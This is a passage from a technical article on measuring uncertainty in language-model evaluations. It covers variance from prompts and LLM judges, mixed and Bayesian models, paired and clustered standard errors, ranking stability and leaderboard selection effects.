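The shares in the middle column are for an average over all the wordings and judges. Multiplying the judges' share by 3, the wording-by-judge share by 15 and so on, then rescaling to 100%, gives the shares for a single judge with a single wording. The wording-by-judge interaction then becomes the largest source of variation. Wording has little effect on average because it makes some judges stricter and others more lenient, but it matters a great deal to anyone who uses only one judge, so the figure of under 0.5% is easy to misread.

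Messing projects that using three wordings and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five wordings, three judges and eight runs would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

On MMLU, by contrast, differences between questions accounted for 80% of the variance and wording for only 2.7%. Messing then compared three ways to spend a fixed budget: running every question three times, using a single wording for as many questions as possible, and following the projections, which meant adding new questions first and new wordings later. Running every question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as following the projections. At large budgets, following the projections also gave half the error of using a single wording, but only after all 200 available questions had been used. The full MMLU has about 14,000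 questions, so a researcher with access to all of them would rarely run out.

Messing had three judges use five wordings to score 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two replies is better. Naive 95% intervals based on one judge and one wording had reasonable coverage with 100 matches, but contained the target only 78% of the time with 2,000. Messing's intervals contained it at least 95% of the time.

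His method was almost certain to pass this test because the target was the average over the same judges and wordings that the method averages. The comparison with human votes is more informative. Averaging raised agreement with individual voters from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges rated replies on a five-point scale, but only from 68.3% to 69.6% when they picked the better reply directly.

### Why the shares differ between tasks

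MMLU is scored with an answer key, so judges can't disagree about its scores. Its questions also range from easy to very hard, whereas 94% of the AILuminate replies were safe and most of the disagreement concerned a few borderline cases.

Each source's share of the variance also depends on the size of the study. In the customer-service example, with the same model, one wording and one judge, items account for 32% of the variance when there are 200 of them and 4% when there are 2,000. Percentages from one study therefore can't be applied directly to another, even on the same benchmark.

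What the judges assess also makes a large difference. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models from different companies read managers' answers to analysts in 1,946 earnings calls. All the models used the same instructions at temperature zero and scored each text on thirteen measures. On average, 34% of the variance came from differences between texts that the models agreed on. Another 33% arose because some models gave higher scores in general, and 32% because models disagreed about particular texts.

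The models agreed on 74% of the variance in sentiment but only 13% of the variance in integrity. Agreement was lowest, at 4%, for a measure that required them to count specific details, such as names, dates and sums of money, and divide by the number of words. That instruction should have left little room for interpretation, but the answers averaged about 3,900 words and the models had no tools, so they probably disagreed because they counted badly.

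Finally, the shares of variation depend on which prompts the researcher includes. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle. They ran each of ten prompts 100 times per model and had software rate the ideas' originality.

| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
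|---|---|---|
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Runs of the same prompt | 11% | 34% |
| Model-by-prompt interaction | 12% | 11% |

The 36% mainly shows that asking for originality works, rather than that the model is sensitive to minor changes in wording. Three of the prompts raised originality by telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet, telling it to avoid generic ideas, or encouraging bold ideas. Rewording the basic prompt, reordering it or adding typing errors made no significant difference. If the prompts had differed only in minor rewordings, their share of the variation would have been far smaller.

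The 11% for runs is based on originality scores that each average all the ideas in one reply, about 48, which removes much of the chance variation. A user who reads only the first idea would see larger differences from run to run. Haase and colleagues tested only one object, so the shares could differ for other creative tasks.

### When the scores compare models

When scores are used to compare models, a judge's general strictness matters less because it lowers every model's score equally. But a judge may favour one model's style, and scoring more items does not remove this model-by-judge interaction from the comparison.

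Anand shows how this limits what a single judge can achieve. Let $\sigma_s^2$ be the variance of the real differences between the tested models and $\sigma_{sj}^2$ the variance of the model-by-judge interaction. With one judge and an unlimited number of items, the generalizability coefficient can't exceed

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2}.$$

He estimated this ceiling from 350,000 judgments, using 14 models with three prompt configurations each. Nine judges rated the answers from 0 to 5.

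| Benchmark | Ceiling, all nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.79 | 0.92 |

With all nine judges, every benchmark falls short of the usual target of 0.8. The panel included a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one, which lowered the ceilings. For a current judge on MT-Bench, the unrounded estimate of the ceiling is 0.798, with a 95% interval from 0.68 to 0.87, so Anand is too definite in concluding that such a judge can't reach 0.8 with any number of items. Still, adding items clearly helps little. With nine judges in the analysis, increasing MT-Bench from 30 items to 80 lowers the smallest difference a single judge can detect from 0.63 points to 0.54.

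Changing the judge's task helped more than adding items. When Anand replaced his general instruction with the one from MT-Bench, which has a ten-point scale and includes reference answers for some questions, the ceiling rose from 0.62 to 0.80. The number of judges needed to reach 0.8 with 30 items fell from 18 to 3.

Asking judges which of two answers was better raised the ceiling to 0.99, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.00. This part of the study covered only 11 systems, all compared with the same older model, GPT-4o-mini. Direct comparison also brings back the effect of position. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

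### Mixed models for right and wrong answers

A linear mixed model isn't ideal for answers that are simply right or wrong, because it can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. A generalized linear mixed model avoids this by working with log-odds. In its simplest form, the probability $p_{mi}$ that model $m$ answers item $i$ correctly is given by

$$\ln\frac{p_{mi}}{1 - p_{mi}} = a_m - d_i,$$

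where $a_m$ is the model's ability and $d_i$ the item's difficulty. The difficulties are a random factor, and the analysis usually assumes that they follow a bell curve. A model with an ability of 1 has an 88% chance on an easy item with a difficulty of −1, but a 27% chance on a hard item with a difficulty of 2.

In NIST AI 800-3, published in February 2026, Keller and colleagues applied mixed models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. They estimated both benchmark accuracy (on the test's own questions) and generalized accuracy (on all similar questions). The usual standard error is too large for benchmark accuracy. It is valid for generalized accuracy, but NIST reports that the mixed model gave similar estimates with narrower intervals. The extra precision depends on additional assumptions about the data, some of which an evaluator can check.

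The mixed model can also reveal differences between tasks with similar average scores. A group of language models scored about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on questions about whether an argument is logically valid. On the table problems, the models answered each question more consistently, but their performance varied more from one question to another. Repeating questions would therefore help an evaluator more on the logic task, while adding new questions would help more on the table task.

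On GPQA-Diamond, the estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. A developer who wants a harder test for language models therefore can't rely on what people find hard.

### Small samples and Bayesian models

Testing an agent can cost hundreds of dollars per task, so evaluators may have only a few results for each type of task. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework, developed at the UK AI Security Institute, that uses hierarchical Bayesian models for such cases. The models are hierarchical because they represent runs within tasks and tasks within subject areas. They are Bayesian because the evaluator starts with a prior, which states which values are plausible, and updates it with the data.

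The main advantage is partial pooling, which combines each area's own result with information from the others. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks on average, and its true success rate in an area typically differs from this by 10 points. It then solves 9 of 10 database tasks. If $\tau^2$ is the variance between areas and $s^2$ the variance of a single result, a simple version of partial pooling gives the agent's own result on $n$ database tasks a weight of

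$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2/n} = \frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.24/10} = 0.29.$$

The estimate is $0.29 \times 90\% + 0.71 \times 60\%$, or 69%. If the agent had solved 90 of 100 tasks, the weight would be 0.81 and the estimate 84%. Pulling the estimate toward 60% protects against lucky streaks, which are common in small samples, but it underestimates an agent that really is exceptional in one area. The prior matters most when there are few data, so evaluators should check whether another reasonable prior changes the conclusion.

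Luettgau and colleagues demonstrate the method on GAIA, using four models at up to four levels of reasoning effort. Models usually solved a task on every run or on none, so the researchers gave each task its own success probability, which fitted the data better. More reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every difficulty level but helped o1 only on easy and medium tasks. The dataset had about ten runs per task but 11,650 results in total, so it doesn't test the claim that the method works with fewer than 20 data points.

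They recommend treating two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This seems mistaken, because an interval can be wide just from running very few tasks, and it would then contain the intervals of models that are much better or worse. The equivalence tests used in bias audits avoid this problem.

### When labels decide a research finding

Social scientists increasingly have language models label texts and then use the labels to test hypotheses. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often the choice of model and prompt leads to a wrong conclusion. They used 18 models, with at least five prompts per task, to repeat 37 labelling tasks from published studies. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether British Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

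A conclusion counted as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels. The model's labels could show a significant difference where the human labels showed none, miss a difference, or reverse its direction. The best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%.

The 31% is the average of two error rates, one for hypotheses where the human labels showed a difference and one for those where they didn't, rather than the overall share of hypotheses that came out wrong. Drawing conclusions at random, with "no difference" half the time and each direction a quarter of the time, would give an average error rate of 62.5%. The smallest models were therefore only slightly better than chance.

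The figure probably overstates the harm done by language models themselves. Error rates approached 70% for hypotheses with p-values near 0.05, where changing a few labels can make a significant result non-significant. A second team of human coders would also have reached different conclusions in some of these cases. But Baumann and colleagues removed texts that the human coders disagreed on, which should have made the models' task easier.

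The choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in errors, compared with 21% for the task and 8% for how accurately the model labelled the texts. A dishonest researcher could still benefit from trying many combinations of model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination produced a false finding, and for 68% of the real differences, at least one reversed the direction.

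A sample of 100 human labels alone gave false positives about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% for a mix of human and model labels without a correction. But small samples miss many real differences, and even with 1,000 human labels the overall risk of error was about 20%. Statistical corrections for the models' errors reduced false positives to the intended level but increased the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points.

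### Assumptions that can fail

Treating wordings as a random factor assumes that they come from a definable population, but nobody has a list of all reasonable prompts to sample from. The wording component will be too small if the researcher uses near-identical paraphrases, and too large if some prompts ask for something different, as happened on MMLU with the wording that didn't ask for a letter. Kishore advises fixing the scoring rules first, then varying only irrelevant features, such as the order of the instructions, and having two experts confirm that the wordings are equivalent. This makes the population clearer, but a result still applies only to wordings of the kind the researcher chose.

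The models also assume that effects add up in a simple way. Messing's formula includes interactions between two factors but combines all more complicated ones in a single term. He found these negligible on AILuminate, though they could be larger elsewhere. His framework also has no term for a judge's preference for one of the tested models, the interaction that limits Anand's comparisons. The choice of scale can also affect the estimates. When Messing analysed MMLU on the log-odds scale, the items' share of the variation hardly changed, but wording's share rose from 2.7% to 6.1%.

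Most studies use too few judges to estimate how much judges differ. In Kishore's simulation with three models, the variance between models was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 4.1. With so few judges, an interval of 1.96 standard errors is too narrow, and the correct factor is 4.3 when there are three judges and their differences dominate the error. Three related judges also provide less information than three unrelated ones. In one of Anand's tests, judges from different model families disagreed about twice as much as judges from the same family.

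Even if all these assumptions hold, a reliable score may not be valid, because it can consistently measure the wrong thing. Messing gives the example of a toxicity test that contains no coded hate speech, which would produce a precise but incomplete result. In Boustanifar and Mansouri's study, the models agreed most on sentiment, with an average rank correlation of 0.85, but their combined scores correlated at only about 0.3 with an established measure based on word lists. Agreement among the models doesn't show which of the two measures is better.

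Kishore built such an error into the simulation by making the models, but not the human raters, rate longer texts higher. The combined ratings from four prompts and three models still had a generalizability coefficient of 0.93 and a correlation of 0.88 with the human ratings. The error became visible only when Kishore subtracted the human rating of each text from the model rating and compared the difference with the text's length. For every 9.5 extra words, the models' ratings rose 0.23 points more than the human ratings.

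## Testing whether one model ranks above another

A leaderboard ranks models by score, however small the gaps between them. To test whether a gap could be due to chance, a researcher needs the standard error of the gap itself, which depends on how closely the two models' answers are related.

### Two models on the same items

Suppose model A answers 80% of 1,000 items correctly and model B answers 77%. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the gap would be

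$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.77 \times 0.23}{1000}} = 0.0184,$$

or 1.84 percentage points. The gap of 3 points is then $z = 1.6$ standard errors from zero, short of the 1.96 that significance at the 5% level requires.

But both models answered the same items, and items that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide from Anthropic, recommends a paired analysis, which takes the correlation $r$ between the two models' item scores into account:

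$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

With a correlation of 0.6, the standard error falls to 1.16 points and $z$ rises to 2.6. The p-value drops from 0.10 to 0.01, although neither model's score has changed.

The item counts show where the extra precision comes from. With a correlation of 0.6, both models are right on about 717 items and both are wrong on 147. Only A is right on 83 items, and only B on 53. McNemar's test, described in the section on counterfactual pairs, uses only the 136 items on which exactly one model is right and gives the same result, $(83-53)/\sqrt{136} = 2.6$.

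Miller uses two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show how comparing totals can mislead. Dreadnought scores about 3 points higher on two of three benchmarks, and Galleon scores 2.5 points higher on the third. Only Galleon's lead is statistically significant, largely because its benchmark has 5,000 questions. Of the other two benchmarks, one has 164 questions and the other has 250, each asked in ten languages.

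A paired analysis requires each model's result on every item, or at least the correlation between the two models' scores. Many published reports give only totals, so readers have to use the unpaired formula. That formula is usually cautious, since the correlation is rarely negative.

Repeated runs help more when both models answer the same items. In Miller's example with 198 questions, increasing the runs per question from one to ten reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. That example assumes very erratic models, with twice as much variance within items as between them. With the variances from the section on repeated runs (0.12 between items and 0.04 within them) and the same correlation of 0.5 between the models' true success rates, ten runs would reduce the smallest detectable difference by only a fifth.

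### Items that come in groups

Many benchmarks ask several questions about one text, or translate one question into several languages. A model that misreads the text may get all its questions wrong, so five such questions provide less information than five unrelated ones. Clustered standard errors allow for this. Let $d_{ic}$ be model A's score minus model B's on item $i$ of group $c$, and $\bar d$ the average difference over all $n$ items. Then

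$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i (d_{ic} - \bar d)\Big)^2}.$$

The formula adds up the deviations within each group, then squares each sum. If the deviations in a group have the same sign, the sum is large and so is the standard error. If they are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the standard error is close to the ordinary one.

The correction can be large. When Miller applied it to real results from Anthropic models, the standard error tripled on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 texts. It nearly doubled on MGSM, the benchmark with questions in ten languages, but rose by only 10% on another reading test.

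A researcher who is still planning her benchmark can estimate the effect in advance. If each group has $m$ items and a share $\rho$ of the variance lies between groups, clustering multiplies the variance by about

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

Suppose the 1,000 items in the example are five questions on each of 200 texts, and $\rho$ for the differences between A and B is 0.3. The variance is then 2.2 times as large, and the standard error rises from 1.16 to 1.72 points. As a result, $z$ falls back to 1.7 and the lead is no longer significant.

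*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested such predictions on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems, many of which share a template. A small model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. With 10 templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

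Qiu corrected for clusters afterwards by resampling whole templates instead of single problems. This raised coverage, but only to 85%, because ten templates are too few to show how much templates differ. With tasks from a single source there is nothing to resample, and this method's coverage fell to zero in one of Qiu's other tests. Estimating $\rho$ from separate pilot data and widening the intervals accordingly worked better, with coverage of 93% to 98%.

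Existing results can serve as the pilot. SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, takes its tasks from 12 software projects, and anyone can download the results submitted for earlier models. Qiu used ten of these submissions to predict how much less precise a 40-task test becomes when the tasks come from only a few projects. Forty tasks from two projects gave about the same precision as 26 chosen at random. The predictions were accurate for a typical model but less so for individual ones. They also concern a single model's score. For a gap between two models, $\rho$ may well be smaller, since a hard template is likely to be hard for both.

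### When there are few items

The factor of 1.96 comes from the bell curve, which describes the average of independent scores well only when there are many of them. For example, if a model solves all 20 tasks in a test, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 3 to 100 items and counted how often different intervals contained the true accuracy. The usual 95% interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies the use of the bell curve. With 100 items, this interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer items it did so less often. The bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed scores, did not fix the problem.

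For a single score, they recommend the Wilson interval, which for $n$ items and an observed accuracy $\hat p$ is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

For 20 successes in 20 tasks, the interval runs from 84% to 100%. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally plausible gives almost the same range.

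Comparing two models is harder. For small paired or clustered samples, only the Bayesian methods in the simulations had roughly the right coverage. The simulations somewhat favour these methods, because the researchers drew the true accuracies from the same distribution that the methods assume. In tests with other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally did at least as well as the usual ones.

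The Bayesian approach also gives the probability that one model is better than the other. If A solves 17 of 20 tasks and B solves 14, and the calculation ignores the pairing, the probability that A is better is 86%. A company that has to pick one of them has good reason to pick A. But the remaining one-in-seven chance that B is at least as good is too high for a published claim that A is better.

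### How stable is the whole order?

With more than two models, a researcher may want to know how far the whole order changes under another prompt or another set of items. Kendall's tau looks at every pair of models. If $C$ pairs have the same order in both rankings and $D$ pairs have the opposite order, then for $n$ models

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Spearman's correlation uses the number of places $d_i$ that each model moves:

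$$\rho_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose five models rank A, B, C, D, E under one prompt and B, A, C, D, E under another. One of the ten pairs has changed order, so tau is 0.8. Two models have each moved one place, so Spearman's correlation is 0.9. Both figures would be the same if D and E had swapped instead of A and B, so neither shows whether the winner changed.

*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, used tau to test how prompts affect the ranking of models. Fifteen models summarised 850 European Union legal documents under three prompts of increasing detail, and the summaries were scored by three metrics. Averaged over the metrics and pairs of prompts, tau was 0.615, which means about 20 of the 105 pairs of models changed order between prompts. When the three metrics were combined into one score, tau rose to 0.683, and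 about 17 pairs changed order.

Individual models moved by up to ten places on one metric and up to seven on the combined score. Small changes in score could cause these moves because the scores in the middle of the ranking were very close together. Changing the prompt moved a typical model's combined score by 0.034, while the best and worst models were 0.242 apart. The top and bottom groups stayed separate under every prompt. On *Brittlebench*, too, most changes in order were a few swaps between neighbouring models.

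The prompts in this test weren't equivalent, because the most detailed one asked for four named sections modelled on the reference summaries. Some models may be better at following such a structure. Dalerci and colleagues don't report how much the ranking changes when the same prompt runs twice, so part of the reordering may be due to chance.

### Will the leader stay in front?

The bootstrap can measure uncertainty in ranks as well as in scores. The researcher draws 1,000 items at random from her 1,000, allowing repeats, scores every model on that draw, and ranks them again. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of a model's ranks form an interval for its rank. The share of draws in which the leader comes first shows how secure the lead is. In the example with A and B, a $z$ of 2.6 means A stays ahead in about 99.5% of draws.

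*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) applied this method to a ranking of eight models by how consistently, not how accurately, they describe a prompt's structure. The ranking identifies the worst model much more reliably than the best. The last model kept its place in 99% of draws, while the top two kept theirs in only 68% and the middle four in 27% to 48%. Average consistency differed more between the last two models (0.39 and 0.58) than between the top two (0.96 and 0.94).

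Sarkar's first-placed model had results for only three prompts, compared with 22 for the runner-up. Sarkar had to discard about 4% of the draws because they contained none of those three prompts. The ranking also depended on the rule for combining results from prompts tested in several rounds, a choice few readers would notice. Two reasonable rules gave different figures for four of the eight models and changed the rank of three.

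In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) show that the top-ranked item can change between samples even when the overall order is stable. They ranked 20 prompts rather than models, but the statistics are the same. For each of three small models, they repeated the ranking on five random subsets of a benchmark. With 200 maths questions per subset, the rankings for Phi-3-mini had an average Spearman correlation of 0.906, yet only two of the ten pairs of subsets agreed on the best prompt. For Mistral 7B on MMLU, each of the five subsets had a different best prompt.

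Clearly bad prompts always ranked near the bottom, which keeps the correlation high, while several good ones were contenders for first place. A high rank correlation is therefore weak evidence that the top model will stay on top. Picking the wrong winner may matter little, though, if the candidates are nearly equal.

Du and colleagues propose picking the prompt with the highest average score minus its standard error, which penalises prompts whose scores vary widely. Their evidence is mixed. With Qwen 2.5 7B on maths questions, the rule raised accuracy from 23% to 31% for subsets of 50 questions but lowered it from 29% to 27% for subsets of 100. With only five subsets, either change could be due to chance.

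### Leaderboards that use votes

On Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of replies, not every model meets every other equally often, and a win against a strong model should count for more than a win against a weak one. The Bradley-Terry model handles both problems by giving each model $i$ a score $\theta_i$, such that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}.$$

Suppose A wins 60 of 100 matches against B, and B wins 60 of 100 against C. Odds of 60 to 40 correspond to a score difference of $\ln(60/40) = 0.41$. If C's score is set at 0, B's is 0.41 and A's is 0.81. The statistical model then predicts that A will beat C in 69% of matches, even without any matches between them.

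Real votes may not fit on a single scale. If A and C did meet and each won 50 of 100 matches, no set of scores would reproduce all three results. The software picks the scores that make the observed votes most probable, and these give A a 53% chance against B and 57% against C. In this calculation, Chatbot Arena counts a tie as one win for each model and any other result as two wins for the winner.

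Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, asked how few votes someone would have to remove to change the top-ranked model. Trying every combination of votes would take too long, so their method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes, and recalculates all the scores. It can miss some reversals, but the recalculation confirms every reversal it reports.

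On Chatbot Arena, removing 0.003% of the votes, or three in every 100,000, was enough to change the top model. The method selects the votes whose removal most affects the ranking, and removing equally few at random would hardly ever change the top model. The result shows that the top two models were practically tied. If A has won 5,003 of 10,000 matches against B, removing seven of A's wins puts B in front, but the 95% interval for A's share of wins (49% to 51%) had already shown that the lead was too small to distinguish from a tie.

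The rankings from MT-Bench were more robust, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its expert voters and carefully written prompts. Larger gaps between the models could also explain this, since the researchers found that robustness depends on gap size. Rankings based on LLM judges' votes were about as fragile as those based on human votes.

### What the published interval leaves out

An interval can also be too narrow because it covers only some of the sources of variation described in the previous section. Messing shows this for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The leaderboard's intervals reflect only how much scores vary when an agent repeats the same tasks. Based on these intervals, 4 of the 16 neighbouring pairs in a ranking of 17 models are clearly separated.

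An agent's score also depends on its harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and runs it step by step. Messing analysed 22,198 trials with six harnesses and found that some models do better with one harness and some with another. This interaction has a standard deviation of 3.5 points. When he included both the interaction and the variation between tasks, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

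The choice of harness alone can hide most small gaps between models. If each model's score varies independently across harnesses with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the gap between two models has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \times 3.5 = 4.9$ points, and a 95% interval from a single harness must extend almost 10 points in each direction.

The published intervals suit someone who will use the same harness for the same tasks, but the wider ones are better for a company that plans to run the model in its own software. The ranking still has some meaning with the wider intervals, because adjacent models are the hardest to separate and the first model may still be clearly better than the last.

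Checking whether intervals overlap can also miss differences that a paired test detects. In the example with 1,000 items, model A's interval runs from 77.5% to 82.5% and model B's from 74.4% to 79.6%. These intervals overlap, but the paired analysis clearly separates the models. Dalerci and colleagues used overlap to compare models on their benchmark and found that 16 of 39 shared the top tier in question answering. Because all the models answered the same questions, a paired test would probably have left fewer in that tier.

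### Reporting the best of several versions

A developer can exploit this uncertainty by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. If $K$ versions are equally good and their measured scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the expected gain from picking the highest is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(Z_1, \dots, Z_K)] \times \sigma,$$

where the $Z$s are independent draws from a standard bell curve.

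| Versions tested | Expected gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |

If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five identical models will on average appear 2.3 points better than it is. The first few extra attempts inflate the best score the most, so even a few unreported attempts matter.

The figure of 27 comes from Llama 4. Messing reports that Singh and colleagues (2025) documented 27 private variants of the model on Chatbot Arena before its launch, with only the top scorer's result published. Those variants presumably differed in quality, so part of the winner's advantage may have been real, and the formula gives only the part due to chance.

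Messing simulated how much a developer could gain from 27 attempts on a leaderboard like Chatbot Arena. He used 4,676 matches, with a median of 163 per model, and measured the gain in Elo points, the unit the site uses for its scores. On the usual Elo scale, a 56-point lead corresponds to winning 58% of matches.

| Who decides the matches | Gain with 163 matches per model | Projected gain with 3,464 matches per model |
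|---|---|---|
| One LLM judge, one wording | 56 | 41 |
| Human voters | 45 | 10 |
| Three LLM judges, five wordings each | 32 | 7 |

Averaging over both prompts and judges cut the gain from 56 points to 32. Averaging over only one of them cut it to 46, about the same as with human voters.

The last column is more relevant to the real Chatbot Arena, where the median model had 3,464 votes at launch. More votes remove most of the chance variation among human voters, but they can't remove the bias of a single judge with a single wording. On these figures, selective submission on the site would gain about 10 points by chance. A leaderboard could remove this gain by scoring the chosen version again on new votes, because luck in the first round doesn't carry over to the second.

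### How large a benchmark has to be

Before comparing two models, a researcher can calculate the smallest difference the test could detect. Anand uses the smallest observed difference that would be significant, which is 1.96 standard errors. Miller uses the smallest true difference that the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. Miller's threshold is larger because the observed difference often falls below the true one. If the true difference is 1.96 standard errors, the test will miss it half the time.

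For models A and B, with a paired standard error of 1.16 points, the two figures are 2.3 and 3.3 points. A true gap of 3 points would therefore produce a significant result in only about 73% of such studies. To choose the number of items, the researcher turns Miller's formula round:

$$n = \frac{2.8^2 \times \text{variance of the item differences}}{(\text{gap})^2}$$

In the example, this variance is 0.135 with pairing, and the corresponding figure without pairing is 0.337.

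| True gap | Items needed, paired | Items needed, unpaired |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 420 | 1,060 |
| 3 points | 1,180 | 2,940 |
| 1 point | 10,600 | 26,500 |

Halving the gap requires four times as many items, so few existing benchmarks can separate models that are one point apart.

When LLM judges do the scoring, the model-by-judge interaction described in the previous section limits what more items can achieve. For $N$ items, $M$ judges and $R$ runs, Anand's minimum detectable difference is

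$$1.96\sqrt{2\left(\frac{\sigma_{sj}^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_{si}^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{sij}^2}{NM} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{NMR}\right)}.$$

The first two variances measure how much a model's relative score depends on the judge and on the item. The third measures how much it depends on particular combinations of judge and item, and the last measures chance variation. Adding items shrinks every term except the first. For MT-Bench, the earlier figures of 0.63 points with 30 items and 0.54 with 80, on a scale from 0 to 5, imply that the minimum would still be about 0.48 with unlimited items. Adding a second judge would lower it to about 0.4 with only 80 items.

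Anand compared these limits with the improvements that other papers claim. The median of 60 improvements was 0.28 points on the same scale. All 17 improvements on MT-Bench were below that benchmark's minimum of 0.54. For papers that report how often one model beats another, the median improvement was 7 percentage points, while the minimum for one judge was about 10 points at the usual benchmark sizes. Of the 53 improvements claimed in these papers, 37 were below that minimum.

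These comparisons don't show that the claims are false. Anand measured the limits with his general instruction and all nine judges, a set-up that distinguishes models less well than MT-Bench's own instruction or a panel of current judges does. His formula also tests whether a lead would hold with another judge, so a smaller lead may still be a reliable finding about the judge a paper used. Readers can't check this for most of the papers, because fewer than half reported any measure of uncertainty.

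### Not separated is not the same as equal

If a test finds no significant gap between two models, they may be equally good, or the test may have been too small. Suppose A scores 0.5 points higher than B, and the models disagree on 13.6% of items, as before. With 100 items, the 90% interval for the gap runs from −5.6 to 6.6 points, so B could easily be several points better or worse. With 1,000 items, it runs from −1.4 to 2.4. The researcher could then use the equivalence test from the section on bias audits to call the models equal to within 3 points, if she had chosen that margin in advance, but not to within 2.

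Treating models as equal whenever the difference between them isn't significant also leads to contradictions. If three models score 80%, 78% and 76% on the 1,000 items, neither 2-point gap is significant ($z = 1.7$), but the 4-point gap is ($z = 3.4$). The middle model would have to equal both of the others, although they aren't equal to each other. Tiers on a leaderboard have the same problem, because their boundaries depend on which model the researcher compares the others with.

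Ranking models can also involve many comparisons. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, so someone who searches a leaderboard for gaps should correct for the number of tests, as in a bias audit. A buyer who chose two models before seeing the leaderboard needs only one test.

Dalerci and colleagues suggest that public agencies choose among the top models by other criteria, such as energy use and transparency. This is sensible if the test was precise enough to rule out any difference in quality that would matter to the agency. Otherwise, the agency may choose a model that makes noticeably more mistakes.
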